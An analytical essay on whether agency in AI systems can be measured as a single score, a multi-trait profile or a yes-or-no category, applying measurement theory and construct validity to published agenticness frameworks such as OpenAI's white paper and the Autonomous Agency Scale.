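# Is agency in AI systems a scalar, a profile or a category?

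## What it would take for agency to be a scalar, a profile or a category

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, many of which it chooses without asking a person. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called a scaffold gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps notes between steps, and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends. With a scaffold, a model that could otherwise only explain how to book a flight can open the airline's site, compare fares, fill in the form and pay. The word "agent" sometimes refers to the model alone and sometimes to the model together with its scaffold, and the difference matters a good deal when people try to measure agency.

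Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. People who build, test or regulate AI often avoid this disagreement by talking about agenticness, the degree to which a system has traits associated with agents, such as planning or acting without approval. Calling a system agentic in this sense doesn't imply that it has a mind. Some of them give a system a single score, or call it more agentic than its predecessor. Others give it a separate value for each trait. Legislators and some theorists ask only whether a system is an agent.

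These habits rest on different assumptions. Giving a system a single score assumes that agenticness is a scalar, an attribute on which any two systems can be ranked or tied, as any two people can be by height. Listing several values assumes that it is a profile, like a blood test that reports iron, glucose and cholesterol separately and gives no overall score for ranking patients. Sorting systems assumes that it is a category, which a system is either in or out of, as a person either holds a driving licence or does not. Any of these assumptions could be false of agency, and testing each one takes different evidence.

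### Numbers that mirror a comparison

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* ranks the representational theory as the most influential mathematical theory of measurement. The theory starts with a set of objects and an observable relation among them. For rods, the relation is "at least as long as", and one observes it by laying two rods side by side. For AI systems, it might be "at least as agentic as", and one might observe it by asking experts to judge pairs of systems, or by watching both systems attempt the same tasks. Measuring agency then means giving each system a number so that A's number is at least as large as B's exactly when A is at least as agentic as B.

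For a finite set of systems, such numbers exist if and only if the relation is what Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call a weak order, meaning that it is connected and transitive. It is connected if, for every pair of systems A and B, A is at least as agentic as B, or B is at least as agentic as A, or both. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as agentic as B and B is at least as agentic as C, A is at least as agentic as C.

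The proof shows how to assign the numbers. Each system's number is the count of systems, including itself, that it is at least as agentic as. If A is at least as agentic as B, then by transitivity every system counted for B is also counted for A, so A's number is at least as large as B's. If A is not at least as agentic as B, then by connectedness B is more agentic than A. Every system counted for A is then also counted for B, and B itself is counted only for B, so B's number is larger. The conditions are also necessary, because the ordering of numbers is connected and transitive, so any relation that matches it must be too.

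The recipe yields an ordinal scale. Three systems numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 2 and 100, since both sets of numbers give the same order. The numbers therefore don't show that the third system is three times as agentic as the first, or that the gap at the top is wider than the gap at the bottom. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, has the same limit. Theorists have long argued over whether assigning numbers in this way counts as measurement. The physicist Norman Campbell thought that order alone did not warrant sums and ratios, while the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who drew up the standard list of scale types, accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers. Luce and Narens (1981) take the stricter view, calling ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement". That seems too harsh for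 practical purposes, since a trustworthy ranking of AI systems would help a buyer or a regulator. But an ordinal scale does rule out most of what people do with scores, including averaging them and plotting their growth.

An interval scale supports those further uses because its differences carry information. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the upper gap is twice the lower one. The claim that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10 depends on where Celsius puts its zero, and it doesn't hold in Fahrenheit. To justify an interval scale of agenticness, one would need to observe whether the step from system A to system B is at least as large as the step from C to D. These comparisons would have to be connected and transitive. They would also have to add up, so that two larger steps taken one after the other always make a larger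 total than two smaller ones, and there would have to be enough systems, finely enough spaced, to match one gap against another. Rods meet these conditions easily because they can be laid end to end, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with agents. A plain ranking of systems can't produce an interval scale, but when two factors jointly determine the ranking, the trade-offs between them can calibrate both. Additive and multiplicative representations of agency take this route.

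Judgments of agency may not even produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a judge compares systems by autonomy, meaning how far they act without human direction or approval, unless they differ widely in planning. The judge puts X above Y and Y above Z. But the small differences in planning add up to a large one between X and Z, in Z's favour, so the judge puts Z above X. These judgments form a cycle, which no assignment of numbers can represent. AI systems are also hard to rank because the same agent may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next.

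*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying this apparatus to AI, starting from the relation "is at least as capable as". Perrier sorts AI measures by scale type. Leaderboard positions are ordinal, while energy use and training time are on ratio scales, which have a true zero. A capability score from a statistical model of test answers might be on an interval scale, though Perrier calls this example hypothetical. Where a system's results vary from run to run, Perrier proposes comparing whole distributions of results. The paper also divides an AI system into layers, from hardware, where instruments measure voltages directly, up to behaviour and emergent traits, which researchers can only infer from indirect signs. Agency belongs near the top. The paper is an outline and doesn't construct a scale for capability or agency. Its most useful point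 here is that a single scale for capability might not exist if a system excels at some tasks and lags at others.

### When neither system is ahead

The table shows three invented systems, scored from 0 to 10 on autonomy and on planning. The last two columns combine these scores into a single composite score, each using different weights.

| System | Autonomy | Planning | Composite, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Composite, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
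|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse controller | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Research assistant | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Mail sorter | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The controller and the research assistant each dominate the mail sorter, because they score higher on both dimensions. Neither dominates the other, so the three systems form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be compared.

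Weighting the scores for autonomy and planning makes it possible to rank the controller against the assistant, but the order depends on the weights. The controller comes out ahead with equal weights, and the assistant does with 0.3 for autonomy and 0.7 for planning. If autonomy has weight *w* and planning has weight 1 − *w*, the controller leads when 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) exceeds 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*), which happens when *w* is above 3/7. The scores give no reason to prefer a weight on one side of 3/7. The mail sorter stays last whatever the weights, as long as both are positive. Comparisons based on dominance therefore hold for any positive weights, while the results of other comparisons depend as much on the choice of weights as on the systems.

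Agreeing on the weights does not fully solve the problem, because a weighted sum requires scores that are more than ordinal. Suppose everyone accepts equal weights, but the planning scores are only ordinal. Relabelling those scores from 2, 3 and 6 to 2, 3 and 8 loses no information. But the assistant's composite rises from 5.0 to 6.0 and it overtakes the controller, though neither system has changed.

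Neither the controller nor the assistant ranks above the other, but that does not make them equal. Suppose an upgraded controller scores 9 on autonomy and still 3 on planning. It ranks above the old controller, but neither above nor below the assistant. If "neither above nor below" meant "equal", both controllers would equal the assistant and therefore each other, but the upgraded one ranks higher.

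In 1941 the mathematicians Dushnik and Miller introduced a precise measure of how far a partial order departs from a single line, called its dimension. The dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to reproduce the partial order, where one system stands above another exactly when every ranking puts it above. A scalar has dimension one. The three systems in the table have dimension two. One ranking puts the controller first, then the assistant, then the mail sorter, and the other swaps the controller and the assistant. Both put the mail sorter last, and they disagree about the other two because the partial order ranks neither above the other.

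This number need not match the number of traits on a score sheet. If ten traits all rank the systems in the same order, the dimension is one, and agenticness is a scalar for those systems. The number also depends on which systems are compared. Two rankings are always enough for five or fewer systems, however many traits are recorded, so finding three dimensions requires at least six systems. This number is also different from the quantity that factor analysis estimates when it looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores.

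A profile still requires measurement, because each of its dimensions must meet the conditions for an order on its own. The profile is only worth keeping if, in some pairs of systems, one ranks higher on one dimension and the other ranks higher on another.

### Lines found and lines drawn

The cutoff that defines a category can mark a real change in the thing being classified, or it can be a line that people chose. When water cools past zero degrees Celsius, it freezes, and its hardness, shape and flow all change together. People don't change in this way when they reach a voting age of eighteen. Legislators needed a line, and choosing seventeen or nineteen would have been a different policy, not a factual mistake. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) allows for both attributes that a person either has or lacks, such as amnesia, and attributes that come in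 degrees, such as cheerfulness.

The claim that agents form a natural category means that they share further properties that other systems lack, and that few cases fall in between. This is an empirical claim, and statisticians can test some versions of it. A line drawn for a purpose should instead be judged by whether it catches the systems it should, whether two inspectors would put the same system on the same side, and whether a developer could avoid it with a trivial change. An inspector only needs to tell which side of the line a system is on, so the underlying scale doesn't have to rank all the systems above the line against one another.

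This is why the three claims can be true together. Temperature is a scalar, and ice and liquid water are still different states. A licensing authority may test eyesight, knowledge of the road and control of the car separately, which gives a profile, and then issue or refuse a licence, which sets a category. For the invented systems, a rule that required at least 4 for autonomy and at least 3 for planning would admit the controller and the assistant and exclude the mail sorter, without using weights. A rule that required a composite of at least 5 would admit the same two systems with equal weights, but would exclude the controller if planning had a weight of 0.7. Nobody can consistently hold both that one line ranks all systems by agenticness and that some two systems are incomparable in agenticness.

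### Whether a score measures agency

A score can meet every formal condition described so far and have nothing to do with agency. For example, systems can be ranked perfectly by the number of letters in their names. Construct validity is the question of how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic account. In their view, the question arises whenever no single outcome adequately defines the attribute. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition. So the investigator collects other results: a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established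 anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or vocational aims. These results support the anxiety reading because a theory of anxiety fits the whole pattern and the rival reading does not.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that tie an attribute to other attributes and to observable events. An attribute without one has no testable content. They also point out that if one researcher means overt assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. People who disagree about whether agency in AI systems requires intentions, or only persistence towards an outcome, have the same problem. No experiment can validate an agency score for both groups until they say which attribute they mean.

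Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the general idea into a study design. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is the absence of too much agreement with measures of other traits. Both matter because every test combines a trait with a method, and scores on two tests may correlate merely because the tests share a format. Their example of failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the subtest of the same kind from a test of general mental alertness, so these correlations gave no sign of a separate social intelligence.

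An agency score could turn out to measure only general capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with capability scores. When standard statistical models extract capabilities from a large set of benchmark results, the dominant one appears to be a proxy for model size. An agency measure that rose and fell with size alone would fail as the social intelligence test did. Campbell and Fiske's design suggests measuring at least two traits, such as agency and knowledge, by at least two methods, such as task runs and expert ratings, and then checking which correlations are high. If every agency test consists of programming tasks in one company's scaffold, the trait can't be separated from the method.

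Later theorists disagreed about how much the word "validity" should cover. For Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, validity is a single overall judgement about the meaning of scores, including the values they carry and the social consequences of acting on them. On this view, if a score decided which AI systems need a licence, and this led developers to hide what their systems do, the score could be criticised on grounds of validity. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 for a much narrower definition, on which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They treated correlations only as evidence about whether these conditions hold, and the consequences of use as a matter for ethics. An advantage of Borsboom's view is that it makes us ask whether anything inside the system produces the scores,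 a question that a large number of correlations can hide.

A score for agency can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single underlying property, and there may be no such property. An infection causes fever, fatigue and a raised white-cell count, so a doctor can use any of them as a sign of it, and a doctor who skips one is still looking for the same infection. Statisticians, by contrast, construct a consumer price index from the prices of food, rent and fuel, and if they leave out rent they have a different index. The signs of an infection should go together because they have a common cause, but the prices in an index need not. Cronbach and Meehl argued that high correlations among a test's items support the test only if the theory of the trait predicts them.

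For agenticness, the difference between an index and a trait is easy to miss because both are measured with the same list of features, such as tool use, planning and long unsupervised runs. Suppose an engineer adds a browser and a memory file to a model and its total score rises. If agenticness is an index, the total rose simply because two of its components did. If it is a trait that causes its indicators, the engineer must have changed the trait, so other indicators that nobody touched should change too, which can be tested. Anyone who builds an index needs to justify which components it includes and how it combines them, while anyone who claims that agenticness is a trait needs evidence that the indicators have a common cause.

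Current AI testing provides rather little of either. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases the target was a composite. The reviewers' example is "agentic capabilities", which one benchmark divided into recognising intent, alignment and producing structured output. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two people reviewed. The sample also ends before the newest agent benchmarks. In *The Validation Crisis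 in Psychology*, Schimmack similarly complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection to this tradition. He argues that some attributes are quantities and others are not, and that we have to discover which are. An attribute is a quantity only if its degrees stand in ratios to one another, as lengths do, and measuring it means estimating those ratios. In his account, psychologists mostly built instruments without ever testing whether abilities and attitudes have this structure. Luce and Suppes, who do not object to psychological measurement in general, make a similar point about ability tests. The tester counts correct answers and adjusts the count to a reference population, but there are no axioms about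 the ability to check. Most AI benchmarks also count correct answers. On Michell's view, a smooth curve of agenticness scores would be no evidence that agenticness is a quantity.

A pragmatist can reply that scientists seldom wait for such proofs. Stevens held that a scale is justified by its usefulness in describing data. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for AI. It points out that units such as the metre came from agreement on convenient reference points, and argues that researchers could agree in the same way on reference points for cognitive capabilities. The paper describes 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge, treats each as a ratio scale, and sets the levels by the share of the world's population that would succeed at a given kind of question.

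Cronbach and Meehl recount how people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, then trusted them over their own skin, and only later had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. So the pragmatists are right that useful numbers can come before proof of a quantity. But thermometers won that trust because their readings showed regularities that might not have appeared. Melting points were constant from sample to sample, and the readings had a nearly linear relation to the pressure of a gas. Agreement settled the unit but did not establish that it measured a single quantity. Romero and colleagues' levels face the same test, because the share of people who can answer a question is a clear number whether or not it corresponds to a single capability in the AI system. For agenticness, a fair compromise is to let people use a provisional scale for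 ranking or for a stated purpose, but not to make claims about distances or rates of growth until similar regularities are found.

### Four questions for any measure of agency

A score, profile or definition of AI agency can apply to a bare model, a model in a particular scaffold, a product with its permissions and human supervisors, or a single episode of use. Readers can begin by asking what it describes, because a value for one does not carry over to another, as the flight-booking example shows.

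The conclusions the numbers support also depend on whether every pair of systems can be compared, whether the comparisons are transitive, and whether there is evidence about the size of the gaps between systems or only about their order. Where the number is a composite, it helps to check which rankings stay the same under other reasonable weights.

Whether the measure's arithmetic is sound and whether it measures agency are separate questions. The case that it measures agency should include a definition that could turn out not to apply, agreement between different methods, evidence that the measure is distinct from general capability and model size, and a clear statement of whether agenticness is supposed to cause the indicators or consist of them.

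The last consideration is the decision the measure will serve. A company choosing among three products may need only a ranking. An engineer deciding which permissions to withhold needs to know which trait is high, which a total score would hide. A regulator needs a boundary that inspectors can apply and developers cannot easily evade. A forecaster estimating how fast agents are improving needs a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful, which is the most demanding requirement.

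## Composite scores: OpenAI's degree of agenticness and the Autonomous Agency Scale

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, covers how to run AI agents safely. They saw no clear line between agents and chatbots such as GPT-4, so they wrote about a system's degree of agenticness. They defined this as how far it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision".

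OpenAI's degree of agenticness has four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A program that answers analytical questions about both law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only classifies questions by subject. Environmental complexity depends on factors such as the number of domains, parties and tools involved, so a program that plays every board game expertly handles more of it than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Independent execution is how reliably it reaches its goals with little human help. OpenAI's example is a car that can drive itself in some circumstances.

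The word "degree" suggests a single quantity, but Shavit and colleagues give no rule for combining the four components into one. Without a rule, their definition ranks two systems only when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Each of their examples compares two systems on a single component, so the problem doesn't arise there. It does arise if we compare across the examples. The self-driving car has more independent execution than the program that answers legal questions, but the program can achieve a wider range of goals, so the definition doesn't determine which is more agentic. Shavit and colleagues nevertheless write that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, which would need either dominance in all those cases or some unstated weighting.

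The components are also hard to measure individually. A coding agent might correct a spelling mistake on a web page with no supervision but need hourly checks while redesigning a database. Its level of independent execution depends on the kind of goal and the kind of environment. A tester could measure supervision on a standard set of tasks, but the choice of tasks would influence the result much as the choice of weights does.

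Shavit and colleagues want to separate agenticness from how well a system performs a given task and how general its abilities are, but goal complexity makes this difficult. A system that can achieve harder goals, and more kinds of them, is more capable and more general in the ordinary sense. Any score that includes goal complexity will therefore rise with general capability, partly because of how the score is defined, and a high correlation between the two would be little evidence about agency.

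None of this matters much for the white paper's purpose, which was to recommend seven practices, such as requiring approval for some actions and keeping agents interruptible. Shavit and colleagues point out that many or all of these practices make sense under other definitions too. The missing rule is a problem for anyone who wants to say how much more agentic one system is than another.

### Where the lists disagree

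In the same year, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) gave a different list of four properties in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They associate greater agency with underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (it affects the world without a human in between), goal-directedness (it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective) and long-term planning. They use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system does all of this once given the topic, so the person no longer has to choose the papers but also loses the chance to choose them.

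Chan and colleagues say that a system has more agency the more of these characteristics it has, "particularly in combination". If the characteristics matter mainly in combination, multiplying their scores looks like a better rule than adding them. A system that scores 4 on directness of impact and 4 on planning has the same sum, 8, as one that scores 7 and 1, but its product is 16 rather than 7.

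Chan and colleagues' remarks about factory robots suggest the same conclusion. They write that many such robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only what they are meant to affect. Autonomy in their scheme corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Adding the characteristics would give the robot a partial score for that directness, whereas multiplying them would give it almost no score if the other characteristics were close to zero. Chan and colleagues don't commit to either rule, and they may not have wanted one.

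People who later used the list had to decide how to combine its four properties. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, loosely followed Chan and colleagues and defined agentic systems as those that show some combination of the four properties to a significant degree. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also drew on newer work and required every system to pass four tests, on autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. To pass on goal complexity, for example, an agent must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a high-level request. An agent that cannot write to a computer fails on environmental interaction, and excellent planning doesn't make up for it. The four tests therefore combine the components into a yes or a no instead of a score.

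In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) collected the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic. They drew these from existing definitions and didn't offer their own. The factors fall into three clusters: environment and goals, user interface and supervision, and system design. The table compares the three lists.

| Feature that counts towards agenticness | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
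|---|---|---|---|
| Complex goals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Complex environment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Little human supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom over how to reach the goal | In the general description, not as a component | Yes | Yes |
| Acting as if towards a quantifiable objective | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Planning | Only as long time horizons | Yes | Yes, as a design feature |
| Taking instructions in ordinary language | No | No | Yes |
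| A language model decides the next step | No | No | Yes |

Operating with little supervision is the only property clearly on every list, and differences among the other properties can greatly change how a system rates. A chess program, for example, acts as if trained to win and plans many moves ahead, so it does well on two of Chan and colleagues' characteristics. It does poorly on Shavit and colleagues' components because it has one kind of goal in one very simple environment.

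The deepest disagreement is about whether a system's design counts towards how agentic it is. Shavit and colleagues look at what a system can achieve, and Chan and colleagues look mostly at how it behaves. Kapoor and colleagues' third cluster also includes how engineers built it. On that view, a system is more agentic if it uses tools, reflects on its own output, or lets a language model control the order of its steps. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which sorts existing tests under Bent's five dimensions of agenticness, finds a similar split between companies. It quotes OpenAI as defining agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

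A more elaborate design does not always help an agent achieve more, as Kapoor and colleagues' experiments show. They tested three elaborate agents, which debug their code, explore alternative solutions or reflect on their mistakes, on 164 short programming problems. They also tested some very simple baselines, one of which just called the model again, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than this baseline, and one of the three cost over fifty times as much to run. Reflection and planning would have raised these agents' scores for design without enabling them to achieve more.

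An agent can also achieve more when its designers leave fewer decisions to the model. An agent called STeP led a benchmark of web tasks with 35.8% accuracy, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next, partly because its developers had written fixed procedures for the particular tasks in the test. To reach a user's profile, for instance, it added a set ending to the web address. A composite score that counts both design and achievement would combine the two, and readers couldn't tell from the total which had changed.

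### A scale that computes a number

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) goes further than any of these lists by averaging its scores. Presgraves, an independent researcher, scores each system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence (memory and identity across sessions), environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. The levels have the same names on every dimension. A Level 0 system does nothing without direct input, Level 1 responds to explicit triggers, and Level 2 follows schedules or preset rules. Level 3 adapts to context within limits. A Level 4 system initiates activity from its own internal state, and a Level 5 system sets and revises its own goals.

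On the Autonomous Agency Scale, agency mostly means self-direction, which Shavit and colleagues deliberately left out. They distinguish agenticness from self-motivation and picture agents that pursue goals people have given them. A system that could run a warehouse for a month on one instruction, then did nothing until the next, would be highly agentic by their definition, but Presgraves would give it very low scores for the time after the month was up. Presgraves similarly contrasts the scale with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete once someone has assigned them.

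Each dimension therefore gets two scores. The active score covers behaviour during a task or conversation that a user has started. The idle score, which Presgraves calls "ambient", covers the time when no user is engaged and no task is running. The first version of the scale had only one score, which did not distinguish agents that are busy only during a task from agents that stay busy afterwards.

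To reach Level 4 when idle, a system must pass Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test. An idle gap is a stretch of time with no user prompt, scheduled trigger or event in the environment. The system passes if it still does something observable that comes from its internal state. If it does nothing observable without those triggers, it gets Level 3 at most, however sophisticated it is during tasks. A nightly batch job earns Level 2, and an appropriate response to an outside event earns Level 3.

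This is a good idea for a test because it specifies what to remove and what to look for. But it is difficult to apply because every computer program runs on a clock of some kind. Presgraves therefore distinguishes a clock that acts as a rule from one that is only a substrate. "Post a quote every hour" is a rule, since one can predict the output from the instruction. A program that runs at regular intervals and outputs whatever its current state produces uses the clock only to get computing time, so its activity can count as self-directed.

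A scheduled job with an open-ended prompt seems to qualify for Level 4. Suppose an engineer sets a timer that prompts a language model every hour to read its notes and write down anything worth saying. Nobody could predict the content from the timer, and the content depends on stored notes, which are arguably an internal state. If a few lines of code can lift a system from Level 2 to Level 4, either the jump is smaller than the names of the levels suggest or the test for Level 4 should be stricter.

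Presgraves applied the scale to six products. Claude Code, Manus and Hermes are agents that carry out tasks, ChatGPT and Siri are consumer assistants, and Airi is a companion system with changing moods and a background process that generates thoughts. Each cell gives the active score, then the idle score.

| Dimension | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
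| Cognitive autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Social agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Self-awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
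| Goal formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Mean | 3.71 / 3.86 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 2.29 / 0.57 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

These scores apply to products, not to the models inside them. ChatGPT scores low because the product mostly acts only when its user prompts it, though Presgraves says the underlying model is highly capable.

### What the averages depend on

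Much of the active ranking needs no averaging. In twelve of the fifteen pairs among the six systems, one system dominates the other, and in a thirteenth, Hermes and Manus have identical active scores. Averaging is needed only to rank Claude Code against Siri and ChatGPT, because Claude Code scores 1 on temporal persistence and the two assistants score 2.

Claude Code's active scores add up to 16 and Siri's to 12, which gives means of 2.29 and 1.71. Claude Code leads by two levels on cognitive autonomy and by one level each on environmental agency, creative agency and goal formation, or five levels in total. Siri leads by one level on temporal persistence. If temporal persistence has *k* times the weight of each other dimension, Claude Code is ahead of Siri when *k* is below 5, tied at 5 and behind above 5. ChatGPT overtakes Claude Code only if *k* exceeds 6.

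A weight five times as large as each of the others is 5/11 of the total, or about 45%. Few people would give memory and identity alone that much weight, so I think the active ranking of Claude Code above Siri is robust, though the scores don't guarantee it.

The idle ranking is more sensitive to the weights. Dominance again settles the order of twelve of the fifteen pairs, and the other three all involve Siri, which scores 2 on temporal persistence and 0 on everything else. Claude Code scores 2 on both cognitive autonomy and creative agency, so its idle total is 4 against Siri's 2. Siri ranks above Claude Code if temporal persistence has more than twice the weight of each other dimension.

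Something similar could happen without anyone deciding to change a weight, because the effect of equal weights depends on how the list is divided. Presgraves divides each dimension into three sub-dimensions. For temporal persistence, these are cross-session memory, memory consolidation and identity continuity. Suppose another researcher listed these three as separate dimensions, left the other six whole, and gave each system its present temporal persistence score on all three. Temporal persistence would then count three times, and Siri would beat Claude Code by 6 to 4.

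The order also changes between the two bands. ChatGPT scores lower than Claude Code when active (1.57 to 2.29) and higher when idle (0.86 to 0.57). Presgraves wisely never combines the two means. If they were combined, Claude Code would lead only if the active mean had more than 2/7 of the weight. If the means were weighted by the hours per day that a system is active and idle, Claude Code would be more agentic for a person who used it eight hours a day, and ChatGPT would be more agentic for a person who used it six. Presgraves lists this kind of weighting as an unsolved problem.

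Averaging would also be a problem even if the weights were settled, because the levels are ordinal. Presgraves acknowledges this and warns that averaging assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weight across dimensions, neither of which anyone has established.

For these six systems, though, unequal gaps between levels don't change the rankings if the gaps are the same on every dimension. From highest to lowest, Claude Code's active scores are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and Siri's are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. Claude Code's score is at least as high at every position, so its total stays higher if we replace the numbers 0 to 5 with any other increasing numbers, such as 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000. The same is true of the higher-scoring system in every pair with different means, in both bands. Relabelling the levels does change the distances between systems. Hermes leads Claude Code by 0.14 and Siri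 leads ChatGPT by 0.14, but the first lead comes from a step from Level 1 to Level 2 and the second from a step from Level 2 to Level 3, so relabelling could make either lead much larger than the other.

The word "identical" is the weak point, because a level would have to mean the same amount of agency on every dimension, and the wording of the tests gives little reason to believe it does. On temporal persistence, a Level 1 system keeps context only within a session and a Level 2 system can retrieve information from earlier sessions, so the step between them is from no lasting memory to some. On self-awareness, a Level 1 system has no internal model of its capabilities or identity, which sounds more like a zero. If the second level of temporal persistence counted as 7 instead of 2, with the higher levels moved up to keep their order, Siri's active total would be 17 and Claude Code's would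 remain 16. Stretching one dimension in this way has the same effect as giving it more weight.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) ran into the same problem in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, where an early version of their typology did not capture similar levels across its dimensions. They rebuilt it with eight dimensions that all progress from non-agentic to general intelligence. Like Presgraves, they matched the levels by judgement, but they then grouped systems into types instead of calculating a mean.

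Comparing systems by rank avoids some of these assumptions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes ranking by the arithmetic mean as the usual practice in AI benchmarking. However, the mean is sensitive to the units of each test. In a simulation in *What are the best systems?* (2022), multiplying one task's scores by a constant substantially changed the mean-based ranking, while a ranking based only on the order of systems within each task stayed the same. On the Autonomous Agency Scale, one can count the dimensions on which each system scores higher. Claude Code scores higher than Siri on four active dimensions and lower on one. For every pair in both bands, this count gives the same order as the means.

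Counting the dimensions on which one system beats another can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three systems rank A, B, C on one dimension, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the last, then A beats B on two dimensions out of three, B beats C, and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of merging rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. *Beyond Arrow* looks for patterns in benchmark results that would prevent such cases. Counting also treats every dimension as equally important, so it doesn't settle how to weight them.

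The choice between a sum and a product, which Chan and colleagues left open, greatly affects composite scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory and embodiment, using a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and then multiplies the results. This penalises lopsided systems, as Chojecki intends, because a zero on any weighted axis makes the total zero. Applied to Presgraves's idle scores, it would leave Airi and Hermes in first and second place but give Manus, Claude Code, Siri and ChatGPT zero each, so ChatGPT would no longer score higher than Claude Code.

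A geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero. By default, Chojecki sets the zero of each axis at the performance of a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned agent built on a single language model. A system that did no better than the baseline on one axis would therefore score zero overall, but the same system could get a respectable score if researchers picked a weaker baseline.

### Who did the scoring

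All of these calculations assume that the scores in the table are correct. That is open to doubt because Presgraves assigned every score alone and also developed Airi, the system that comes first in both bands. Presgraves discloses this in the paper and invites others to rescore the systems. Until they do, nobody knows how closely two raters would agree.

If raters disagreed by one level on one dimension, a system's mean would change by a seventh of a point, or 0.14, which is Manus's entire active lead over Claude Code and Siri's over ChatGPT. The wording of the levels leaves room for such disagreements. Level 4 for environmental agency requires a system to monitor its surroundings and act on them without task prompts. Presgraves gives the three task agents that level for handling files, running code and directing other agents, but they do all of this during tasks set by a user. A stricter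 rater might well give them a 3.

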